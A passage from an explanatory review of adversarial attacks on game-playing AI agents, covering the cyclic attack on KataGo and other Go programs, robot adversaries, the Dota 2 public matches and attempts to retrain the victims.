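The win rates alone don't show that search improves KataGo's judgement. The adversary plans for a victim that doesn't search, so it predicts the victim's moves less accurately as the victim searches more. A victim with more visits might also build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues tested judgement separately, using ten games that KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, Pelrine found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. When KataGo searched these positions again, it chose a winning move in five of the ten with 50,000 visits and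 in eight with 500,000.

More training let the adversary recover some of its effectiveness. In games that the earlier version won, KataGo's last chance to avoid losing came about 6.4 moves before the capture, on average. In games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, it came about 8.4 moves before, so KataGo would have had to search further ahead to avoid the loss. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits. It chose a losing move in all five, even after examining a billion continuations from each.

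Part of the victim's remaining protection seems to come from the adversary's poor model of it. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in 5 of those it made a mistake from a winning position. When Wang and colleagues replayed those five positions with A-MCTS-R, the adversary found a correct move in all of them, although one required simulating each of the victim's turns with 100,000 visits. Winning all five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

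A rough simulation may provide much of this gain. With 100 simulated visits, the adversary found the right move in three of the five positions. This simulation adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, while KataGo was using a million.

Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. Searching more than that did not help and may have made it worse.

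### What the attack cost

The cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 days to train, about 14% of the estimate for KataGo. It was already winning 65% of games against the patched program with 4,096 visits after training with 4.7% as much computation as KataGo, and 94% after training with 7.6% as much.

The gap was even larger in training games. The adversary needed about a million, and KataGo about 57 million. Much of the computation went into running the victim, because each game against a victim with 131,072 visits per move is extremely slow. Attackers who can download an agent can run these practice games on their own hardware. If the agent runs on its owner's server instead, the owner would have to supply that computation and would probably notice a stranger requesting a million games.

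### Beaten by a novice

Despite its extensive training, the adversary that beat KataGo was not a better Go player than KataGo. Wang and colleagues showed this by having a member of their team play it and win.

Tony Wang, the study's lead author and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points with either colour. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu.

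These human opponents had one advantage over KataGo, because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. An accurate model of a human opponent might have helped the adversary, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have helped much, since the attacks often fail even against other versions of KataGo. By the end of its training, the pass adversary beat the strongest network almost every time but an older, weaker one only about 22% of the time. A player that was simply good at Go would have done better against the weaker network.

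A single rating for each player can't describe these results. On the Elo scale, winning 97.3% of games puts a player about 620 points above its opponent. The team estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is rated at least 4,500, so the adversary would be above 5,100. The top human was rated 3,845. Tony Wang, who beat the adversary twice, would presumably be rated above the adversary.

Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that Go becomes nearly transitive at high levels of skill, and Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against expecting this of KataGo. How much the result weakens the claim depends on which players the claim covers. Among players who are trying to play Go well, a higher rating probably still predicts the winner. Wang and colleagues assume this themselves when they estimate KataGo's strength by chaining together results between different strong programs. But the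 adversary can't play Go well and still beats one of the strongest players in the world, so we can infer very little about KataGo's exploitability from its top rating.

Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw. A player who wants to win at Go has little reason to give away most of the board and build a group that looks dead. The adversary began with random moves, received a reward only for beating KataGo, and learned what worked over about a million games.

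## Why the victims fail: evidence from their inputs and internals

There are four main explanations for why strong agents lose to opponents that should be easy to beat, such as one that lies on the ground or gives away most of a Go board. The victim may be facing something it never met in training. The adversary may be misleading the victim through what it observes. The design of the victim's neural network may make some patterns hard to recognise. Or self-play may produce the relevant situations so rarely that the agent never learns to handle them. Several of these explanations could apply to the same agent.

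### Unfamiliar opponents

Blockers and wrestlers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of their games, even though their behaviour was strange, so strangeness alone does not explain the victims' defeats. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most victims can cope with unfamiliar observations unless someone has optimised those observations to cause mistakes. The evidence is weaker for the penalty kickers, who often fail to score even against a goalkeeper that does not move.

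Odd play alone was not enough against KataGo either, at least with the patch that stops it from passing too early. Wang and colleagues tried several simple scripted attacks on the patched program, and none worked well.

A Go program can fail in a strange position without any adversary. Wang and colleagues built such a position by hand, with Black's stones in separate columns beside a large white group. Black can always win with a simple rule: whenever White plays between two of the columns, connect them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rule is hard for KataGo because Black has to follow it over many moves without a mistake. No normal game would reach this position, though, and an adversary can exploit a weakness only if it can steer the game to a position that exposes it.

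### Blinding the runner

The robot adversaries might have won by physically blocking their victims. To test this, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" copy of the runner in You Shall Not Pass. It had the same network, but its inputs for the opponent's position always showed a blocker in a typical starting pose. The masked runner couldn't see the adversary but could still sense contact with it and trip over it.

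| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The same adversary lost 99% of its games to the blind runner. Its wins against the sighted runner therefore come almost entirely from what that runner sees, rather than from physical obstruction. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear pattern in the other games.

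The four results also form a cycle. The adversary beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the blind runner, which beats the adversary.

An ideal reasoner facing a fixed opponent never does worse on average for having more information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner evidently can't ignore the adversary's body. Its owner can't solve the problem by blinding it, because the blind runner loses to ordinary blockers far more often. (Some of that loss may come from giving a network a frozen input that it never trained with. A runner trained blind from the start might do better.)

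The masking test shows that the runner fails because of how it responds to the adversary's position, but not why training produced that response.

### Ants and humanoids

Image classifiers seem to be easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers. Gleave and colleagues expected the same of robots, because an adversary that controls more of the numbers in its victim's observations can search more combinations for a harmful one. When they compared the two sumo games, adversaries did much worse as four-legged ants, whose joint positions contribute 15 numbers to the opponent's observations, than as humanoids, whose joint positions contribute 24.

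This fits the hypothesis, but the two robots differ in much more than the number of joint positions. An ant has four legs and is presumably harder to topple, so it may stay upright when given confusing inputs that would make a humanoid fall. A more controlled test would keep the same victim and vary how many of the adversary's joints it observes.

### Activity inside the robots' networks

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of the 128 internal units in the victim's policy network over 20,000 time steps against each of several opponents. They fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 20 bell-shaped clusters, to the activity recorded against one ordinary opponent. They then used this model to calculate how probable the activity recorded against the other opponents was.

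The victim's internal activity was least probable against the adversary. In most of the games, its activity against other ordinary opponents was almost as probable as its activity in fresh data from the original opponent.

The adversary pushes the victim's network into unusual states, but the network's activity was only slightly more probable against a random opponent, which hardly ever wins outside the penalty game. In Sumo Humans, some ordinary opponents produced activity as improbable as the random opponent did. Using this measure to detect attacks would therefore produce many false alarms, and it can't be used to identify which unusual states make the victim fall.

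Gleave and colleagues also used t-SNE to draw two-dimensional maps of the victims' network activity. On the map for one penalty kicker, the points were most scattered against the adversary, less scattered against the random opponent, and least scattered against an ordinary goalkeeper. This could mean that the adversary drives the network through a wider range of states, but the evidence is weak because t-SNE distorts distances.

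### KataGo's confidence

KataGo's estimates of its own chance of winning help show whether it fails to detect the danger to its ring of stones or detects it but chooses a poor defence.

The estimates point to the second, because they usually stay above 99% until shortly before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error in these predictions by cross-entropy, which is

$$-\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the program gave to the result that actually happened. A program that gives itself a 99% chance and then loses has an error of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. One that calls the game even has an error of 0.69 whoever wins. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's error was high for most of the game and approached its normal self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

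In some games, the victim's estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss. In one game, it swung between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a stone at the same spot. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident. This doesn't prove the adversary's network is better at evaluating rings, because it has learned to predict the results of games against this particular victim, which usually loses.

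An owner who watched only KataGo's win estimate would have no warning until it was too late to save the group.

### When search trusts a wrong estimate

Tree search is supposed to catch errors like this by looking ahead. In an early version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues describe how it failed in AlphaZero. Their attacker filled most of the board and waited for AlphaZero to pass. The pass ended the game, and AlphaZero lost under the computer's scoring.

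Errors in AlphaZero's policy and value networks combined to cause the failure. The policy network gave passing a very low probability, so the search was unlikely to examine it. In the search formula given earlier, with $\alpha = 1$ and a probability of 0.1%, the bonus for an unexamined move is still below 0.03 after 800 visits. Passing therefore appeared in the search tree only near the very end of the game. At that point, the value network rated the position after a pass at 1.0, a certain win.

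With enough search, AlphaZero found that passing was bad, and in one case its estimate of the pass's value fell to 0.23. It still passed because it chooses moves by how often it has examined them, and its high early estimate had already led it to examine the pass many times.

Search could fix KataGo's pass error more easily because the policy head rated passing highly, so even a short search would examine the pass early. A wrong value estimate is more harmful when the policy head also keeps the search from examining moves that would reveal the error.

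Timbers and colleagues guess that AlphaZero encountered boards like these only early in its self-play training and later forgot that such positions lead to a loss. They based this guess on example games and did not test it.

### One stone apart

The cyclic attack always involves a ring of stones, but also a huge lead for the victim, a crowded board and many unusual moves by the adversary. To find out whether the ring itself matters, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, from a game that a human player won against KataGo, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change affects the score by at most a point and doesn't alter which groups are alive, how many liberties they have or what the best next move is.

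Many versions of KataGo's network evaluate the two boards very differently. This is the best evidence that the ring causes the misjudgement, because little else differs between them.

Wang and colleagues then looked for where in the network the two boards begin to produce different values. Each main layer of KataGo's network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out in a position built by hand and, more faintly, in one where the ring was safe. They did not stand out when the ring was already broken and the researchers moved a stone that did not affect it.

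KataGo's developers trained later versions of the network on positions with rings. Wang and colleagues compared the original network with one of these versions on the same board, and the largest differences at layer 26 were again in the same channels.

However, layer 26 may only be where an earlier error becomes easy to see. Across whole layers, the later version starts to diverge from the original after about layer 11, and the gap becomes pronounced around layers 21 and 22. To show that the channels cause the error, researchers would have to overwrite their values and check whether KataGo's judgement improves. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a possible target for such interventions.

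A full explanation would trace how the network works out whether a ring is safe, but no one seems to have published one yet. *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, a study of the internals of the Go program Leela Zero, mentions the cyclic attack as an interesting case for these methods but doesn't explain it.

### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed a mechanism for the failure in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. Apart from some board-wide summaries, each layer of KataGo's convolutional network updates a point using information only from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information from across the board therefore has to travel one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

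A network like this could count a group's liberties by passing totals along its stones. In a stripped-down version, each stone $i$ touches $e_i$ empty points that no other stone touches. At every layer, it takes the total from the stone on its left and adds its own:

$$m_{t+1}(i) = m_t(i-1) + e_i, \qquad m_0(i) = 0.$$

If the stones form a line, the total at the right-hand end grows until it includes every liberty once, and then stops. A ring has no end, so the total keeps growing as the same liberties are counted again. If the ring has $n$ stones and $L$ liberties, the total is $L$ after $n$ layers and $2L$ after $2n$. A ring of 16 stones with three liberties is in serious danger, but after 32 layers it would seem to have six. KataGo would then greatly overestimate the group's safety and leave it undefended.

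To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is more complicated to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple rule almost always works. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

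According to the essay, this can't be the full explanation, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems where a group has liberties inside it. Wu replies that his theory predicts this success, since those groups don't form large rings. He found that the misjudgement usually disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group is still completely surrounded. It also makes no difference whether most of the liberties are inside or outside the ring. Three other convolutional Go programs also badly misjudged the rings when he ran them on test positions.

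Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutions and the scarcity of rings in the training data were the main reason for the failure, even if the details of his counting rule were wrong. Nobody has found the rule inside the network. He said a different type of network might or might not do better.

### A Go program without convolutions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer. The transformer divides the board into 2×2 squares of points, and in every layer each square can draw information directly from every other, so information about one side of a ring doesn't have to travel around it stone by stone.

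Training the new program took the equivalent of 563 days on a single V100 chip. It learned only from self-play games, so it couldn't have picked up the flaw by imitating convolutional programs. Its estimated strength is about that of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move and slightly higher with 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it when the transformer used 512 visits. A player that loses to novices should win practically none. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The new attack also works by capturing a ring, and KataGo's developer classes it as a cyclic attack in commenting on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research.

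(The extra training took 409 V100 days, on top of the 2,223 that had gone into the original adversary. In total, the adversary used several times as much computation as its victim, so this result is evidence of a shared flaw and not of a cheap attack.)

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a smaller convolutional program with the same settings. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that adversary wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training, and further training made them stronger at Go and more vulnerable. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower level of skill, which might mean transformers are slightly more robust.

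The transformer was highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, and it misjudged a hand-built ring on an 11-by-11 board. This suggests that the problem is not simply that 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring, since a shallow network should do better on small boards, where there is less to analyse. KataGo's original weakness appeared on boards of 12 by 12 and larger, so the transformer was no better on small boards. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might still solve the problem.

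The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions. *Vision transformer*, the team's web page about the experiment, states that this rules out convolutions as the root cause. But convolutions could still make the weakness worse, or convolutional and transformer networks could make similar errors for different reasons. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues report that a network combining the two designs was more robust on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. The architecture therefore seems to affect how severe the weakness is without being its only source.

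### What self-play leaves out

Convolutions are no longer a sufficient explanation, so Tseng and colleagues call self-play "a likely remaining candidate". If a program wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, its opponent in self-play makes the same error and doesn't attack it. The final result then appears to confirm the evaluation.

Other weaknesses in Go programs fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues describe a complicated opening called the flying dagger, which KataGo did not learn to handle properly through self-play. KataGo's developers fixed this by manually adding a large collection of variations to the training games. The transformer was trained without that collection, and its one loss to a professional came after he played the flying dagger.

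KataGo probably did see some large rings in training. If even 0.01% of its 57 million training games had contained one, that would be 5,700 games. But these games were probably too few, and too rarely decided by a successful attack, for training to favor a better rule. According to Wu, after KataGo's developers had a few tenths of a percent of training games start from positions with rings, its predictions in many such positions changed dramatically within two months. The original network could therefore have learned more about rings than it did.

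Scarce training examples of rings can't fully explain KataGo's mistakes, because adversaries later found new kinds of ring that the retrained versions still misjudged. People who learn to recognise one kind can usually recognise the others. KataGo seems to learn about particular rings without forming a general idea of a ring, which may be a limitation of how neural networks learn, whatever games they train on.

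Tseng and colleagues note that the combined network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge* learned from existing games by humans and convolutional programs, without any self-play. Its remaining weakness suggests that a lack of instructive games may matter more than self-play itself, although some of those games came from programs trained by self-play.

For Go, the evidence is fairly strong that the ring itself triggers the error and that the error doesn't depend on convolutions. The evidence that self-play is the underlying cause is weaker, because it consists mostly of ruling out one alternative. A direct test would be to train the same network to the same strength against a wide variety of opponents, including some that attack rings, and then train a new adversary against it. For the robots, the masking test shows how the adversary wins, but no experiment has yet compared self-play with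 another way of training the same victim.

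## Attacks without access to the victim: transfer, human players and public matches

Every attack described so far relied on practice games against the victim, which an owner can prevent by keeping the agent private. But if a similar agent is public, an attacker can practise against it and hope the same play works on the private one. The attacks on Go programs are a good test of how well secrecy protects an agent, because the leading programs learned in much the same way and several are free to download.

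### The trained adversary against other programs

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo. Wang and colleagues ran it unchanged against two other programs trained by self-play. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. At these settings, both programs usually beat KataGo when KataGo uses 128 visits, so they are probably superhuman.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF. The adversary is so weak at ordinary Go that even a few wins suggest some of the attack transferred. Most of it did not, since the same adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

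A likely reason for the drop is that the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. Leela Zero and ELF often reply differently, so the adversary plans for moves they don't play. The amount of search doesn't explain the drop, because the adversary still won 82% of its games against KataGo with a million visits.

Transfer between versions of KataGo was uneven. The adversary won all 50 games against a newer, larger KataGo network (at 200 visits) that it had never trained against. That network dates from just before KataGo's developers began training on ring positions, so making the network bigger had not removed the weakness.

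In another test, Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the strongest network and another against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each adversary did better against the network it had trained against, whatever the victim's search budget.

The clearest comparison is between two networks that differ in design but learned from the same self-play games and had both trained on ring positions. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary further against one of them until it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, but it won only 12.75% against the other. Its win rate against the original KataGo network also fell, from 97.3% to 55.8%. The adversary's play evidently depends on details that vary between networks, even those that learned from the same games.

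### A person learns the attack

Pelrine learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then used it himself, without a computer's help. FAR AI and Wang and colleagues report these results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on the public server KGS | No handicap | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot receives 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won every game |
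| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and its operators had no connection with the team. In the one game Pelrine lost to it, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. FAR AI lists one win at each of the two 100,000-visit settings and doesn't give the number of attempts, so these results show that the attack can work there but not how often.

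The most striking game is the one in which the bot received nine handicap stones. Each stone is a free move before the game starts, and Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine of them would almost never lose to anyone. The handicap made the attack slightly harder, because the bot's stones already surrounded the area where Pelrine wanted to build. By move 141 he had encircled the bot's group, but so loosely that it could easily have survived. The bot didn't find any of the ways out, lost the group and resigned.

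Pelrine follows the adversary's plan of placing a small group as bait and capturing the ring that forms around it. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the small group in place by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of the ring's stones could be saved.

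Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the same attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, Sai and FineArt. FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent and isn't available to download, so an attacker couldn't have trained an adversary against it. But a human player could learn the method from games against KataGo and then try it on FineArt.

### Why the idea transfers better than the network

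David Wu points out in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, that Leela Zero and ELF misjudge rings in the same way as KataGo but may prefer different moves. The moves that get one program to build a ring and leave it undefended may therefore not work on another.

This would explain the difference between Pelrine and the adversary. Pelrine knows that he needs a ring, can see whether he has one, and can try another way to get it if the program doesn't play the moves he needs. In the game against Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, he passed up a safe connecting move at move 95 to try to surround the ring. At move 156, Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it did not.

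Training rewarded the adversary only for beating KataGo, so it did not distinguish tactics that work against every program with this weakness from tactics that work only against KataGo. The adversary's search also models its opponent as KataGo.

Pelrine is also a far better Go player than the adversary, so he can hold territory elsewhere and is less likely to make a mistake during the capture. This must explain some of his success, but ordinary skill alone would not have been enough, since even top professionals normally lose to these programs. A forum user in the same thread mentions a 5 kyu player, a middling amateur, who also reported using the attack successfully. If that report is right, the attack doesn't require an expert. A better test would have players of several strengths use it against the same programs and would count every game.

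### What secrecy protects

Secrecy protected the other Go programs from most of what the adversary had learned, because much of it was specific to KataGo. It also prevents attackers from training the adversary further against a private agent, and such training can greatly increase the adversary's win rate. The vision transformer, for example, rarely lost to the original adversary but lost most of its games once the adversary had trained against it.

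However, secrecy did little to protect the programs from the general strategy. A person can use the cyclic attack without access to the victim's weights or outputs, and may need only a few games. Even if the owner of a private agent limited each stranger to ten games a day, the agent might still lose most of them.

All these Go programs derive from the same method, self-play combined with tree search, and most use similar networks. A private agent trained in a very different way might not share the weakness. Its owner can find out by testing it, as often as necessary, against every attack that works on similar public programs. Owners of other Go programs could therefore use the public attacks on KataGo to test their own programs, and opponents could use the same attacks to try to win.

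### Ke Jie and Shin Jin-seo

In August 2026, the Chinese professional Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post on a Chinese news portal, he said researchers had first used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same. In his account, the human plays chaotically, the program follows along, and the human can win even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap.

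This sounds like a loose description of the cyclic attack, including Pelrine's nine-stone game, so it adds little independent evidence. It also makes the attack sound easier than it is, because odd play alone did not beat the patched KataGo. The moves have to build towards a capture while the program evaluates them as bad.

Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw. The claim is plausible because AlphaGo was an earlier program of the same general kind, but nobody outside DeepMind can test it.

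A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. Pelrine had already beaten KataGo by 2023, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) calls Shin the first human to do so. The Korean reporter 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully calls Shin the first professional to beat it in an official game, and notes that he received a two-stone handicap.

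The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 put the handicap at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. KataGo therefore made up about 12 points of its deficit in the second game. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which relays a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, says Shin started the third game 18.5 points ahead, so KataGo made up about 7 points in that game. KataGo would presumably have won both games without the handicap.

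Shin aimed to protect his lead. Before the third game, he said he would avoid fights and take secure territory. 观察者网 describes a calm game that he controlled from about move 80. Neither report mentions a captured ring or any other trick.

According to 羊城晚报, Shin opened the second game with the flying dagger because it settles a large part of the board early, which leaves a stronger opponent less room to catch up. The opening was once a weak point of KataGo's, but its developers had long since dealt with that.

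Pelrine beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, while Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone handicap to win. The versions and settings of KataGo differed, but not by nearly enough to account for a difference of roughly eleven stones. Pelrine won by exploiting a specific weakness in the bot rather than by being better at Go than Shin. Shin's win reflects his general skill, so it gives KataGo's users very little evidence of how exploitable it is.

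### What the public found without a trained adversary

Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of their two exploits, but some people already knew that Go programs misjudge rings. Wu dates that discovery to around 2020 or 2021. According to Wang and colleagues, people didn't know that an opponent could consistently create such positions and win with them.

Players and developers had also found other weaknesses. Go programs often misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and sometimes miscounted the liberties of very large groups. Opponents could occasionally win by mirroring the program's moves. To handle ladders and liberties, KataGo's developers wrote separate code that calculates the answers and passes them to the network. None of the known weaknesses had let opponents reliably beat the best programs at high search budgets without following an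 exact sequence of moves.

Human players' trust in the programs may have helped hide the ring weakness. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program leaves one of its groups undefended, opponents almost always assume it has an answer ready. In the cyclic attack, the program leaves its ring undefended because it has misjudged the position. A strong player who trusted the program's judgment would look for a better move elsewhere.

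Members of the public did much better when a developer invited them to look for exploits. At a tournament in August 2017, OpenAI presented a bot for a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and it beat several leading professionals. OpenAI then let people at the tournament try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017).

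One method was to lure the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map. With its soldiers gone, the bot eventually lost its tower and the game. Another was to buy an unusual pair of cheap items that made the player faster than the bot at the start. The last was to hit the bot with several difficult attacks in quick succession, which only very good players could manage.

The chase looks much like an adversarial policy. It is an odd way to play, and it works because the bot responds badly to it. The difficult attacks are closer to ordinary skilled play. Several players won with the same methods, so their wins were not just luck.

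OpenAI ran a larger public test of OpenAI Five in April 2019. The system played the full team game with a restricted choice of characters, and anyone could enter a team over four days. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 teams.

These totals show that some teams won more than once. If each of the 29 teams won at least once, 13 wins remain, so at least 16 teams won exactly once. The average chance of beating OpenAI Five was about 0.6% per game. At that rate, the winning teams would have needed roughly 2,200 more games, nearly a third of all the games in the event, to win another 13. So some of them were almost certainly better than average at beating OpenAI Five, either because they were strong teams or because they had found something that worked repeatedly,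 but the totals alone don't show which.

Losing few public games is only weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. If a trick had never worked in 7,257 games, we could be fairly confident that similar players would succeed with it less than once in about 2,400 games. But that bound may not hold for an opponent who practises for much longer. The average team in the 2019 event played 2.3 games, whereas the cyclic adversary trained on about a million.

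The players' goals matter too. KataGo's users had little reason to look for exploits, while the visitors who played the Dota bot in 2017 were invited to win by any means. Nobody has given the public the same task for both, so the Dota bot may also have been easier to beat than KataGo.

A win that other people can repeat is much stronger evidence than a low number of losses, even under uncontrolled conditions. Trying the same play against other opponents can show whether the win comes from an exploit or from skill. The adversary that uses the cyclic attack loses to beginners, which indicates that its wins come from an exploit. Public tournaments rarely include such a check, and the totals from OpenAI's 2019 event don't show how the winning teams fared against human opponents.

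## Attempts to make agents resist trained adversaries

An owner who learns of an attack can retrain the agent and test it against the same adversary. Retrained agents regularly win this rematch, but that only shows they can counter one way of playing. A harder test is to freeze the retrained agent and train a new adversary against it, as any attacker with access to the new version could do. In games too large to solve, no agent seems to have clearly passed this test.

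The second test can make a vulnerable agent look safe if the attack is stopped before the adversary has trained enough. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, runs each attack until the win rate stops rising and then averages the last five measurements. Against a frozen agent called ByteRL, the attacker's best single measurement was 97.0%, but its final average was 90.1%, close to the 90.4% that an earlier study had found.

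### Retraining the robots

Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the runner in You Shall Not Pass by continuing its training against the adversary that wins by lying on the ground. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then froze the retrained runner and trained new adversaries against it. These won at least as often as the first adversary originally had, but they did so by touching the runner and tripping it, which the first had not needed to do.

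Retraining also made the runner worse against ordinary blockers. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost the ability to get past them. One retrained against both did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of their games, up from just under half before retraining. The original runner may have relied on cues that help against ordinary opponents but that an adversary can manipulate, which would fit the blind runner's results in the masking test.

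Training against a single adversary might offer too little variety. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained victims against a whole population of opponents in two simple games. A new adversary needed more time steps to learn an exploit against these victims than against victims trained by self-play, and larger populations gave more protection. However, the method did not rule out attacks, and the games were far simpler than those with humanoid robots.

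### Retraining KataGo

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, had 0.08% of the program's self-play games start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online found other kinds of ring-shaped group, which he added, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The rest of the training continued as before.

According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' website, the May 2023 version of the resulting network beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using any search. It did much worse against the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained further to beat it. That adversary won 7 of 40 games even when KataGo used 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but it built the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

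Tseng and colleagues continued the contest against two later networks. In the last column, the cost of each adversary includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of all the computation that went into the victim:

| KataGo network | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
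| May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(The original attack cost 10% here and about 14% by Wang and colleagues' reckoning, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate for KataGo's own training.)

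The cyclic adversary of December 2023 almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's retraining had left fewer shapes that worked. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary and the gift adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. But KataGo was again vulnerable to a newly trained adversary. This one started from the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network and needed only 293 more V100 days of training. It was still improving when the team stopped.

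At least part of the rise from 27% to 56% at 65,536 visits comes from a better attack. The newer adversary also beat the December network in 35% of games at that setting, more than the adversary trained against that network did. The rise therefore doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to exploit.

Retraining seems to have made the attack harder for people to carry out too. Pelrine had rarely lost to a KataGo bot when he used the original strategy, but he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the new cyclic attack. However, *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, reports that after studying the adversary that builds bigger rings, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

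### The gift attack

To encourage different attacks, Tseng and colleagues started the gift adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings. The new adversary instead induces KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

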